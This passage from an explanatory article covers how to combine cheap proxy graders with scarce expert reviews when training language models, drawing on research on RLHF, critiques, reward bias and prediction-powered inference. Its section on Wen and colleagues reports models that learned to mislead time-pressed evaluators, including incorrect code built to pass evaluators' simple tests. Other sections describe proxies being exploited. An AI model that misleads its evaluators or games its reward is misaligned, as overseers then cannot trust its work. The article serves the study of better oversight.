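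Evans and colleagues recommended tasks where answers improve gradually with more work, and where an answer carries more information than a probability for a yes-or-no question. They also suggested recording the individual steps people take while deliberating. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with them, has since discontinued its data-collection app, according to its *Predicting Slow Judgments*. The researchers had trouble training the language models available in 2018 on such a small dataset, and today's models are far better at reading questions. But a better model can't make up for the fact that quick and slow judgments barely differ in the data.

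### Short time limits and a policy that changes

A time limit that suits one model's outputs may be too short for another's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human evaluations of a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates human judgments. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering or computer science students. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing which version of the model had produced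 them.

Groups of three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct answers for the passages, and a full set of tests determined them for the programs. The researchers could therefore compare hurried verdicts with much more careful ones.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
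| Passages, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. With the first reward model, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than chance. They spent at least as much time as before training, still using the full three minutes on the passages and averaging 558 seconds out of a possible 600 on the programs, up from 540. But Wen and colleagues did not try longer limits, so the study can't show how many of the errors more time would have prevented.

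The programming task shows how a shortcut taken under time pressure can end up in the reward. In a pilot, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, even when the evaluator wrote three to five. The incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on tests.

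Later work has weakened the study as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the software had cut off the passages after 482 tokens. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages. The policy could still learn to sound convincing, even though it usually had no way to learn the right answer.

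Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and gave both the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two settings, although they found that the software had shortened about a third of the programming problems too.

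The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. Some human evaluation does work this way, but withholding the passages means that the results describe a policy whose reward could not depend on whether its answers were true.

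The human measurements remain valid for the models in the study. Evaluators with the same amount of time made more mistakes when judging the trained model's outputs. The company should therefore repeat its time test during training, using new drafts. If 20 in 100 verdicts now change between one and four hours, up from 9, four hours may no longer be enough, and a comparison with eight hours would show whether it is.

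### Splitting the evaluation into smaller questions

When one evaluation takes too long, a project can divide it into parts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) did this to train a model to summarise whole novels. Software split each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, people trained the model by writing or comparing summaries, and they read only the text that the model had just summarised.

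A labeler took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and more than another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long in total as one of the smaller tasks. In the time it takes to collect 100,000 small judgments and sample summaries, the labelers could have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

The researchers still had to run the long evaluation to find out whether the small judgments led to a good summary. They chose 40 popular books from 2020, had two people read each one in full, and asked them to rate the final summaries. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people.

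The new error arises when the model summarises one part without the context of the others. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. People who judge the next level see only the summary, so they have no reason to object. Such errors accumulate, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level. For illustration, if an evaluation depends on ten separate answers, each right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 74% of the time.

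Some faults also can't be found by checking each part separately. Suppose the company's junior reviewers confirm that the study reports a saving of $25,000 a year, that the bus draft copies the figure correctly, and that an extra cost of $150,000 divided by that saving gives six years. The payback time is still wrong, because the buses in the study didn't drive the same distance as the client's, and none of the three checks covers that. Someone therefore has to judge the whole draft with access to the original sources. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labelers consult the original text might have kept errors from accumulating as much, although it would have made the task somewhat harder.

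The project also saved time by having labelers compare more than two summaries of each passage they read. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries of it took about 1.5, or 4 minutes in total. When labelers compared three summaries of the same passage with each other, the average fell to 1.8 minutes per comparison. These three comparisons contain less information than three comparisons on separate passages, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. The expert in the running example could save time in the same way by judging several drafts on the bus question together.

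### Critiques written by a model

A model can also save expert time by pointing out possible faults, so that the expert spends less time searching for them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) provided early evidence that even poor assistance could help. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions, some about long texts and under a time limit, while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without help.

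McAleese and colleagues trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique code. They tested it on answers in which a person had already found a clear fault, and asked other contractors to compare critiques without knowing who had written them. The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons, and a critique by a person working with CriticGPT to one by a person working alone in 60%.

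The researchers also had CriticGPT review answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in half of the answers, for example, the reviews would have found such faults in 12% of all the "flawless" answers. Some of the gain therefore comes from choosing which answers to review again, which is useful in itself.

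Critiques also report faults that don't exist. CriticGPT reported more non-existent bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and people who worked with it fell in between. If the expert spends 20 minutes disproving three invented errors in a bus report, that takes a twelfth of her four hours. A critique may also steer her attention. In the CriticGPT study, contractors who started from a ready-made critique often kept or deleted its comments but added their own less often. The expert could write her verdict before she sees the critique, so the company can tell which faults she found unaided.

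A critic helps the evaluator less if it can't find the fault either. In another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, and could not run the code. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had generated a great many solutions to find such difficult pairs, while the critic had only one attempt at each. A company could face the same imbalance if it trains a policy with a lot of computing and reviews it with a critic that uses little.

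The time test can also measure the value of a critique. Suppose that, for each of 100 reports, the expert gives a verdict after four hours, then spends half an hour checking a critique that costs $1 to generate (all figures invented). The extra cost is $5,100. If six verdicts change, each change costs $850, far less than the $20,000 per change for another four hours of unaided review. The company should ask another expert to check those six, because a false criticism can also change a verdict. It should also avoid using the same model as both critic and automated grader, because the critic would then probably miss the same faults as the proxy.

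### Training on judgments made after different amounts of reflection

A reviewer's opinion after ten minutes may help predict the opinion she would reach with more time. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals, Cotra suggests training a model in stages (a curriculum) on judgments that people make after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then testing whether it can predict their judgments after five hours. If it can, the model has learned something about how people change their minds, and its predictions might be more reliable than judgments people make after an hour.

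The company could divide its $40,000 equally between the four lengths of review.

| Time per judgment | Cost of one | Number for $10,000 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.67 | 6,000 | Training |
| 10 minutes | $16.67 | 600 | Training |
| 1 hour | $100 | 100 | Training |
| 5 hours | $500 | 20 | Testing only |

The proposal reports no results, so its benefit can't be compared with the measured gains from critiques and smaller questions. The closest evidence is Evans and colleagues' experiment, in which the quick and slow judgments were too similar to teach an algorithm much. Cotra's wider range of times addresses that problem, because an expert can do far more in five hours than in one minute.

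The curriculum could fail if long reflection reveals something that shorter reflection gives no sign of. Suppose an expert scores a bus report 8 after one minute, 7.5 after ten minutes and 7 after an hour. A model that continues the trend would predict about 6.5 after five hours. But in the fifth hour she discovers that the study behind the savings figure covers much longer routes, and gives the report a 3. Her earlier scores gave no hint of this, so the model could have predicted it only from the report and its sources. The 20 five-hour reviews can expose such failures if they are common, but a fault that affects one report in 50 would be absent from all 20 about two-thirds of the time.

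## Choosing a proxy and testing it before training

The company could train on several kinds of cheap score, including the running example's automated grader. The table compares five of them, with illustrative costs and examples.

| Proxy | Cost per draft | What it can judge | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | Under $0.001 | Whether links open and columns add up | Passes faults that no rule covers, fails sound but unusual work |
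| Reward model | $0.002, plus the cost of its training data | Drafts similar to those people have judged | Rewards features that accompany quality, such as length |
| LLM judge with a rubric | $0.04 | Any criterion someone can put into words | Reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, or favours its own model's style |
| Quick human rating (15 minutes) | $25 | What a reader notices without opening the sources | Misses faults that take longer to find |
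| Early outcome, such as the client accepting the report | Little money, but weeks of waiting | Only drafts that reach a client | Rewards whatever pleases the client at first |

Unit tests are rule-based checks for software that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, describe them as inherently incomplete and point out that rewards for mathematics usually don't check intermediate steps. Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers write many of them to validate one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works.

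A reward model doesn't need written rules, but it can learn to reward features that happened to coincide with approval in its training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) names length bias as one of the unexpected problems of this kind of training.

An LLM judge can apply criteria that no simple program could check. Several methods give the judge a rubric written by a person or a model, including *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), cited by Ye and Benton (2026) in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. A judge's verdict can be right even when its reasoning is not. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques by people and found that 26% and 34% of the correct verdicts from two strong 2025 models came with flawed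 critiques. Because a judge choosing between two responses has only two possible answers, it can easily be right by luck or by a shortcut that may stop working once the policy's outputs change.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well models of different prices could tell a sound critique from a flawed one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $15 per million tokens, was right in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 mini, at $2, in 49%. When the models measured how closely each critique matched the main points of a human critique, accuracy rose to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for GPT-5 mini. The test had only 49 examples, but it suggests that an expert's written critique can make a cheap grader more accurate than an expensive one without it.

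Quick human ratings are too expensive to collect for every draft, since $40,000 would buy only 1,600 of them. The company could train a reward model on them, but the model would also miss whatever hurried readers miss.

### Gaps between cheap scores and expert judgment

Software projects have both automated tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so researchers can compare the two directly. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. The changes were attempts at tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

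Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted, and they accepted 68% of these. METR divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejections were about style or project standards, but others were for changes that broke other code or did not solve the problem.

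The tests rarely rejected valid changes. When maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues, they found a valid change for only one issue. The sample is small, however, and OpenAI reports overly strict tests in the same benchmark, so a project shouldn't assume that its own tests can only be too lenient.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen with newer models, but METR treats this as weak evidence because it depends on the choice of models.

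An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), checked agents' work by hand for faults such as missing tests and documentation. It covered only 18 tasks, but they were much larger, with human solutions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agents often wrote working code that a project could not easily use as it was.

The closest measurement for professional documents comes from Patwardhan and colleagues (October 2025), who trained a model to imitate their expert graders. The model agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts and 50% expected by chance.

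That is a good result for a cheap grader, but it is weaker evidence of how well the grader would work as a training reward. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader used GPT-5 and was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own responses. The researchers also left out 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access. Without access, a grader could not open the sources of the bus report. Finally, each comparison was between a model's work and a human's, while training compares several outputs from the same policy, which are probably harder to tell apart.

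### Why training depends on comparisons within a prompt

For each prompt, a typical training algorithm generates several outputs and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An output's advantage is its score minus that average. If the grader gives eight bus drafts an average of 6, a draft with a 7 has an advantage of 1. Ye and Benton use advantages to estimate, before training, whether a proxy will raise the expert's scores.

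Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes output y for prompt x, R(x, y) the expert's score, and A(x, y) the proxy's advantage. The policy's expected expert score is

J = average over prompts of Σ π(y|x) R(x, y),

where the sum covers all possible outputs. A training step changes the probabilities but not the expert's opinion of any given output, so

ΔJ = average over prompts of Σ Δπ(y|x) R(x, y).

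Now suppose that the step changes each probability in proportion to its current size and to the proxy's advantage, with a small step size η:

Δπ(y|x) ≈ η π(y|x) A(x, y).

Substituting this into the previous line gives

ΔJ ≈ η × average of A(x, y) R(x, y),

where the average is over prompts and the outputs the policy writes for them. To first order, then, the gain in the expensive evaluation is proportional to the average product of the proxy's advantage and the expert's score. The result is approximate because a real neural network can't adjust each output separately. Making one draft more likely also changes the probability of similar drafts.

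Only differences between outputs for the same prompt matter, because the proxy's advantages average zero for each prompt. Adding 3 points to all the expert's scores for one prompt, for example, would leave the result unchanged. The within-prompt correlation measures how well the proxy and the expert agree on these differences. It is the correlation between their scores for each prompt's outputs, averaged over the prompts. It runs from −1, where the proxy always ranks the outputs in reverse, to 1.

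A correlation calculated over all the drafts together can be badly misleading, as in this invented example.

| Prompt | Draft | Expert's score | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The overall correlation is high, at 0.72, because the expert and the proxy both give higher scores to the drafts for prompt A, which may be an easier question. But for each prompt, the proxy gives the worse draft the higher score, so the within-prompt correlation is −1.

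In the formula, the proxy's advantages for each prompt are −1 for the first draft and 1 for the second. The average product of advantage and expert score is (−1 × 8 + 1 × 6) / 2 = −1 for prompt A and (−1 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 2 = −1 for prompt B. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either draft and η is 0.1, the first step lowers the probability of the better draft to 45% and raises that of the worse one to 55%. The expected expert score for prompt A falls from 7 to 6.9, while the average proxy score rises.

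How much the proxy's scores vary also matters. If a grader gives every draft on a question a 7, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

### How many reviews the test takes

Ye and Benton found that measuring the within-prompt correlation precisely takes about 1,000 scored outputs. To compare graders, they used 50 or 60 prompts with 16 outputs each. They could afford this because their "expert" was a strong language model, which graded short stories in one experiment and research plans in the other. At $400 a review, 1,000 human reviews would cost the company $400,000, ten times its review budget.

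A smaller test can still rule out a useless grader. Suppose the expert reviews two drafts for each of 50 questions, which uses the whole $40,000. With only two drafts, the correlation for each question is either 1 or −1, so the average is the share of pairs the grader ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. If the grader ranks 35 pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, the average is 0.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.65. The grader is almost certainly better than chance, but the company couldn't tell it from a grader whose true average was 0.3. A result from pairs also isn't directly comparable with a correlation from groups of 16.

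Once the expert has reviewed those 100 drafts, testing another automated grader on them costs $4. Ye and Benton tried 10 or 20 versions of the grading prompt this way and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. The correlation with the expert varied by around 0.1 in either direction between versions, so the wording was worth testing. They also averaged several grades of the same output, which raised the correlation. Averaging six grades per draft would cost the company $24,000 over 100,000 drafts.

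Choosing the best of many graders on the same reviews makes the winner look better than it is. The result of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.13. If 20 equally good graders had independent errors of that size, the winner would look about 0.24 better than it was. The company should check the winner on a few new reviews.

Ye and Benton recommend choosing the proxy with the higher correlation when the candidates were made in similar ways, such as two rubrics from the same procedure. They are more cautious about treating a positive correlation as a guarantee, because the correlation tended to fall during training and the expert's scores sometimes dropped even while it was positive.

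### Which errors do damage

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of cases in which it scores the preferred output highest. This measure weights every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues studied how individual mistakes affect training and found that some do no harm and a few help.

| Proxy's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful: training can move towards the bad output |
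| A bad output that the policy writes often gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average at the start | Usually harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| An output that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless, because it has almost no influence on training |
| A mediocre output gets a very low score, and the policy writes it more often than the best one | Can help: the policy doesn't settle for it |

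The last case looks odd because a wrong reward can work better than the true one. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else. In their simplest setting, training pushes each output up at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

Suppose (these probabilities are invented) that the policy starts with a 1% chance of writing the best output, a 20% chance of the mediocre one and a 79% chance of a single bad one. Its average reward is −0.62, so the best output has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. Multiplied by their probabilities, these give 0.016 and 0.284, so training pushes up the mediocre output about 18 times as fast. Soon the policy writes almost nothing else, and its average reward is close to 0.8. Progress towards 1 is then extremely slow because it hardly ever produces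 the best output.

If the proxy also wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output has a positive advantage, and the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

This example also shows a limit of the first-order formula. On the starting policy, the distorted reward has a correlation of only 0.22 with the true reward, and its predicted immediate gain is about a seventeenth of what the true reward would give. A company that looked only at the first step would reject the distorted reward, even though it reaches the best output sooner. The within-prompt correlation is therefore better at detecting a grader that pushes training in the wrong direction than at predicting the result of a long training run.

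Shang and colleagues found that partial credit doesn't always help. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When both were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed, so the difference in difficulty is not the only factor. If the company's policy already formats its reports well but rarely checks its sources, giving generous marks for formatting is risky.

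Two graders with the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects. Suppose each ranks 80% of pairs correctly, but one makes its mistakes among poor drafts that it scores below average anyway. It would do far less damage than the other, which gives top marks to the polished drafts with misread sources that the policy often writes.

Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes in which all the worse outputs still score below the policy's average. They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model that stood in for the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their theory assumes one prompt and exact calculations at every step, in a model much simpler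 than a real language model. The theory explains why accuracy can rank proxies badly, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable replacement.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If testing shows that a grader favours long drafts, the obvious fix is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* on a small Llama model trained with a reward model. They compared no penalty with two penalty sizes and ran each version four times.

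| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a project that used only that test would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. After a correction makes one undesirable feature less rewarding, training exploits a related feature.

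Length and confidence are related because caveats add length. A length penalty on the bus draft would reward cutting the sentence "these savings come from buses that drove twice as far". The draft would then sound more certain but be less useful to the client.

The usual checks can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models. Across all responses, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one.

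They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test outputs can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true reward of every output is known. The same corrected reward can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, because the policies produce different outputs. They surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. Twelve showed that the trained model improved, but not what happened to its other biases. The training experiment used only one language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

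Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward on outputs it helped select. Developers can train a model briefly or use best-of-N selection, which means generating N outputs for a prompt and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. They should then measure the outputs' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeat the test with at least two different starting models.

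For the running example, the policy could write eight drafts for each of 25 questions, and grading all 200 would cost $8. For each question, the expert would then review the draft the grader scored highest and a random one, without knowing which was which. Those 50 reviews would cost $20,000. Suppose her scores for drafts on the same question have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with the grader's. Her scores for the selected drafts should then average about 0.85 points higher than for the random ones, with a margin of error of about 0.8. A difference of that size is barely enough to show that the grader helps, but she can also check whether the selected drafts are longer, sound more certain or leave out more caveats than the random ones.

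## Combining the two signals without inheriting the proxy's bias

Suppose the company has chosen a grader and spent its $40,000 on expert reviews of 100 randomly chosen drafts. A good way to use the reviews is to measure the grader's error and subtract it. The simplest alternative is to pool both kinds of score and treat each one as equally reliable, but the reviews would then make up only 0.1% of the scores, and the other 99,900 would come from the grader. If the grader gives high marks to drafts with misread sources, the policy will learn to misread sources, whatever the expert found. Counting each review a hundred times would reduce this problem but not remove it.

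### Labels of rising cost

To combine cheap and expensive signals without inheriting the proxy's bias, Christiano's 2016 algorithm uses a series of labels z¹, z², …, zⁿ, each more expensive than the last. The final label, zⁿ, is the true reward y. The algorithm trains predictors that each estimate the next label in the series, so the plentiful cheap labels help to estimate the rare expensive ones. When the learner obtains an expensive label, the algorithm adds a correction equal to the difference between the label and its prediction, divided by the probability of obtaining that label.

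With one cheap label and one expensive one, the reward for a draft is

prediction + (expert's score − prediction) / p, if the expert reviews it,

prediction, if she does not,

where p is the probability of a review. Suppose the prediction is 7, the expert would give the draft a 3, and she reviews one draft in 1,000. The reward is usually 7, but once in 1,000 times it is 7 − 4 × 1,000, or −3,993. The average, 0.999 × 7 + 0.001 × (−3,993), is exactly 3. Dividing by p makes up for the 999 similar drafts that she doesn't review.

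The drawback is that this draft's reward is too noisy to judge the draft on its own, with a standard deviation of about 126 points on a ten-point scale. Averages over many drafts are much less noisy. If the company reviews exactly 100 of its 100,000 drafts, the corrected average is the average prediction across all drafts plus the average residual of the reviewed drafts.

A mid-priced label can make the budget go further. In a hypothetical example, the company spends $10,000 on 15-minute ratings of 400 drafts and $30,000 on full expert reviews of 75 of those. The grader's scores average 7.0 over all the drafts. The quick ratings average 0.6 below the grader's scores on the 400, and the expert's scores average 0.9 below the quick ratings on the 75. The estimated expert average over all the drafts is therefore 7.0 − 0.6 − 0.9, or 5.5.

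This beats 100 full reviews only if the quick ratings account for enough of the grader's error. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 3.25. If the quick ratings account for 2.25 of that and the remaining error is unrelated to them, the estimate has a variance of 2.25/400 + 1/75, or 0.019, compared with 3.25/100, or 0.033, for 100 full reviews. If they account for only 0.36, the variance is 0.36/400 + 2.89/75, or 0.039, and the company would have done better without them.

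### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians know this correction as prediction-powered inference. A later version, PPI++, adds a number λ that controls how much the predictions count. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, gives a formula for averages that, in the running example, becomes

estimate = Ȳ + λ (F_other − F_reviewed).

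Here Ȳ is the expert's average on the drafts she reviewed, F_reviewed is the grader's average on the same drafts, and F_other is its average on the rest. Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader. Setting it to 1 gives the average grade plus the average residual, as in Christiano's algorithm. (Averaging the grades over all the drafts, including the reviewed ones, only changes λ slightly.)

Suppose the expert's scores average 5.2 on her 100 drafts, while the grader's average 6.8 on those drafts and 7.0 on the others. The reviewed drafts probably happened to be slightly worse than usual. With λ = 1, we add the 0.2 difference between the grader's averages to the expert's average, so the estimate is 5.4.

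The estimate is unbiased because the expert reviewed a random sample. The grader's two averages therefore have the same expected value, however wrong the grader is, so their difference multiplied by a fixed λ is zero on average. The estimate then has the same expected value as the expert's average, which is the true value. This assumes that the company chose λ without looking at these reviews.

The choice of λ therefore affects only the noise. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and there are n reviewed drafts and N others, the estimate has a variance of

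1/n − 2λρ/n + λ² (1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance of the expert's average alone, the second is the reduction from the correlation, and the third is the noise in the grader's two averages. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best λ, ρN/(N + n). With 100 reviews and 10,000 further grades, the first term is 0.0100, and the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation | Best λ | Variance at best λ | Worth this many reviews | Variance at λ = 1 | Worth this many reviews |
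|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.0037 | 273 | 0.0041 | 244 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0075 | 133 | 0.0101 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.0091 | 110 | 0.0141 | 71 |

When the correlation is 0.8, adding 10,000 grades for $400 improves precision as much as adding 173 reviews for $69,200. Even an unlimited number of grades would raise the effective total only from 273 reviews to 278.

Whether the extra signal helps depends on λ, as the last row shows. With a correlation of 0.3 and λ = 1, adding the grader raises the variance by 41%, which is equivalent to discarding 29 of the company's reviews. At λ = 1, the grader helps only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

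A company that doesn't know the correlation has to estimate λ from its reviews, which adds noise. For normally distributed scores and a very large number of grades, the grader helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of reviews. That threshold is 0.10 with 100 reviews and 0.35 with ten. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, cite a proof by Mani and colleagues that PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone when the correlation is below a threshold that depends on n. They also cite a result by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. With such a judge, 100 reviews could give at most the precision of 200 reviews alone.

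Divekar estimated the share of relevant results among the top four in a shopping search, using 30 human labels and 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Adding the model's judgments to the human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels would have achieved alone. A smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, reduced it to 3.86 and cost $79 instead of $946. Judging 3,000 queries worked nearly as well as judging 60,000.

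He also used the method to rank three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgments. A test on live customers later confirmed the ranking. The versions could not be distinguished using the model's judgments alone, because these inflated all three scores by similar amounts. The experts produced the 100 labels in two hours, so this ranking is weak evidence of how well the correction works when one label takes four hours and two experts often disagree.

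As Divekar notes, the human labels must come from the same distribution as the other outputs. If the expert picks the drafts that look interesting, the average residual applies only to those drafts. She can review some kinds of draft more often than others, but the company then has to divide each residual by that draft's probability of review, as Christiano's algorithm does. Reviews from the first week of training also can't correct grades from the fifth week if the policy has since begun producing different kinds of drafts.

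### From averages to training updates

The grader scores drafts 1.6 points too high on average, but correcting this doesn't improve training, because subtracting 1.6 from every grade leaves every advantage unchanged. The correlations above also mix drafts for different questions, while training depends on the correlation within drafts for the same question.

The correction therefore has to apply to the training update. An algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number for each adjustable weight in the network, which gives the direction and strength of the change. Replacing each average in the formula with an average gradient gives

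g = g_expert + λ (g_grader, other − g_grader, reviewed).

Here g_expert is the gradient from the reviewed drafts with the expert's scores, and the other two gradients use the grader's scores. The two grader gradients have the same expected value, so the update is unbiased for the same reason as before. If the grader overrates long drafts, the resulting bias is equal in the two grader gradients on average and cancels for any λ.

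Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, analysed this update and called the method PP-SSL. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one human label, σₑ² the variance of the difference between the human and proxy gradients on the same example, and r the ratio n/N. Their recommended weight is

λ* = 1/(1 + r) × σ²/(σ² + σₑ²).

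The formula gives the proxy less weight the more the two gradients differ. Because it minimises an upper bound on the variance, the weight it gives is not always the best one. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, σₑ² is 0.4, and the formula gives a weight of 0.71 when the best value is 0.79. For an uncorrelated grader, it gives 0.33 when the best value is 0. The bound also contains a factor of 4, so with r at 0.01 it guarantees an improvement over human labels alone only when σₑ² is below about a third of σ².

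In practice nobody knows these variances, so Shoham and colleagues adjust λ after every update to reduce the average squared length of g. This reduces the noise because the expected gradient is the same for every λ. They use each new λ in the next round, after drawing new examples, so the update stays unbiased. They report better results than pooling or earlier prediction-powered methods on regression and classification tasks in which the proxy did badly on one subgroup of the data. A grader that handles most reports well but misjudges those about vehicle fleets has a similar problem, although these tasks did not involve training a language model on preferences.

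### Debiased preference training

Many projects train on pairs of outputs instead of scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the other, compared with a frozen reference model, and needs no separate reward model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the residual correction to its loss, the quantity that training reduces:

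corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label).

The first average covers the pairs that only the AI judged, and the second covers the pairs that people judged too. If the person and the AI agree on a pair, the bracket is zero, so only disagreements change the loss. With 10,000 AI-labelled pairs, 100 human-labelled ones and all weights w equal to 1, one disagreement has as much influence as 100 pairs that only the AI judged.

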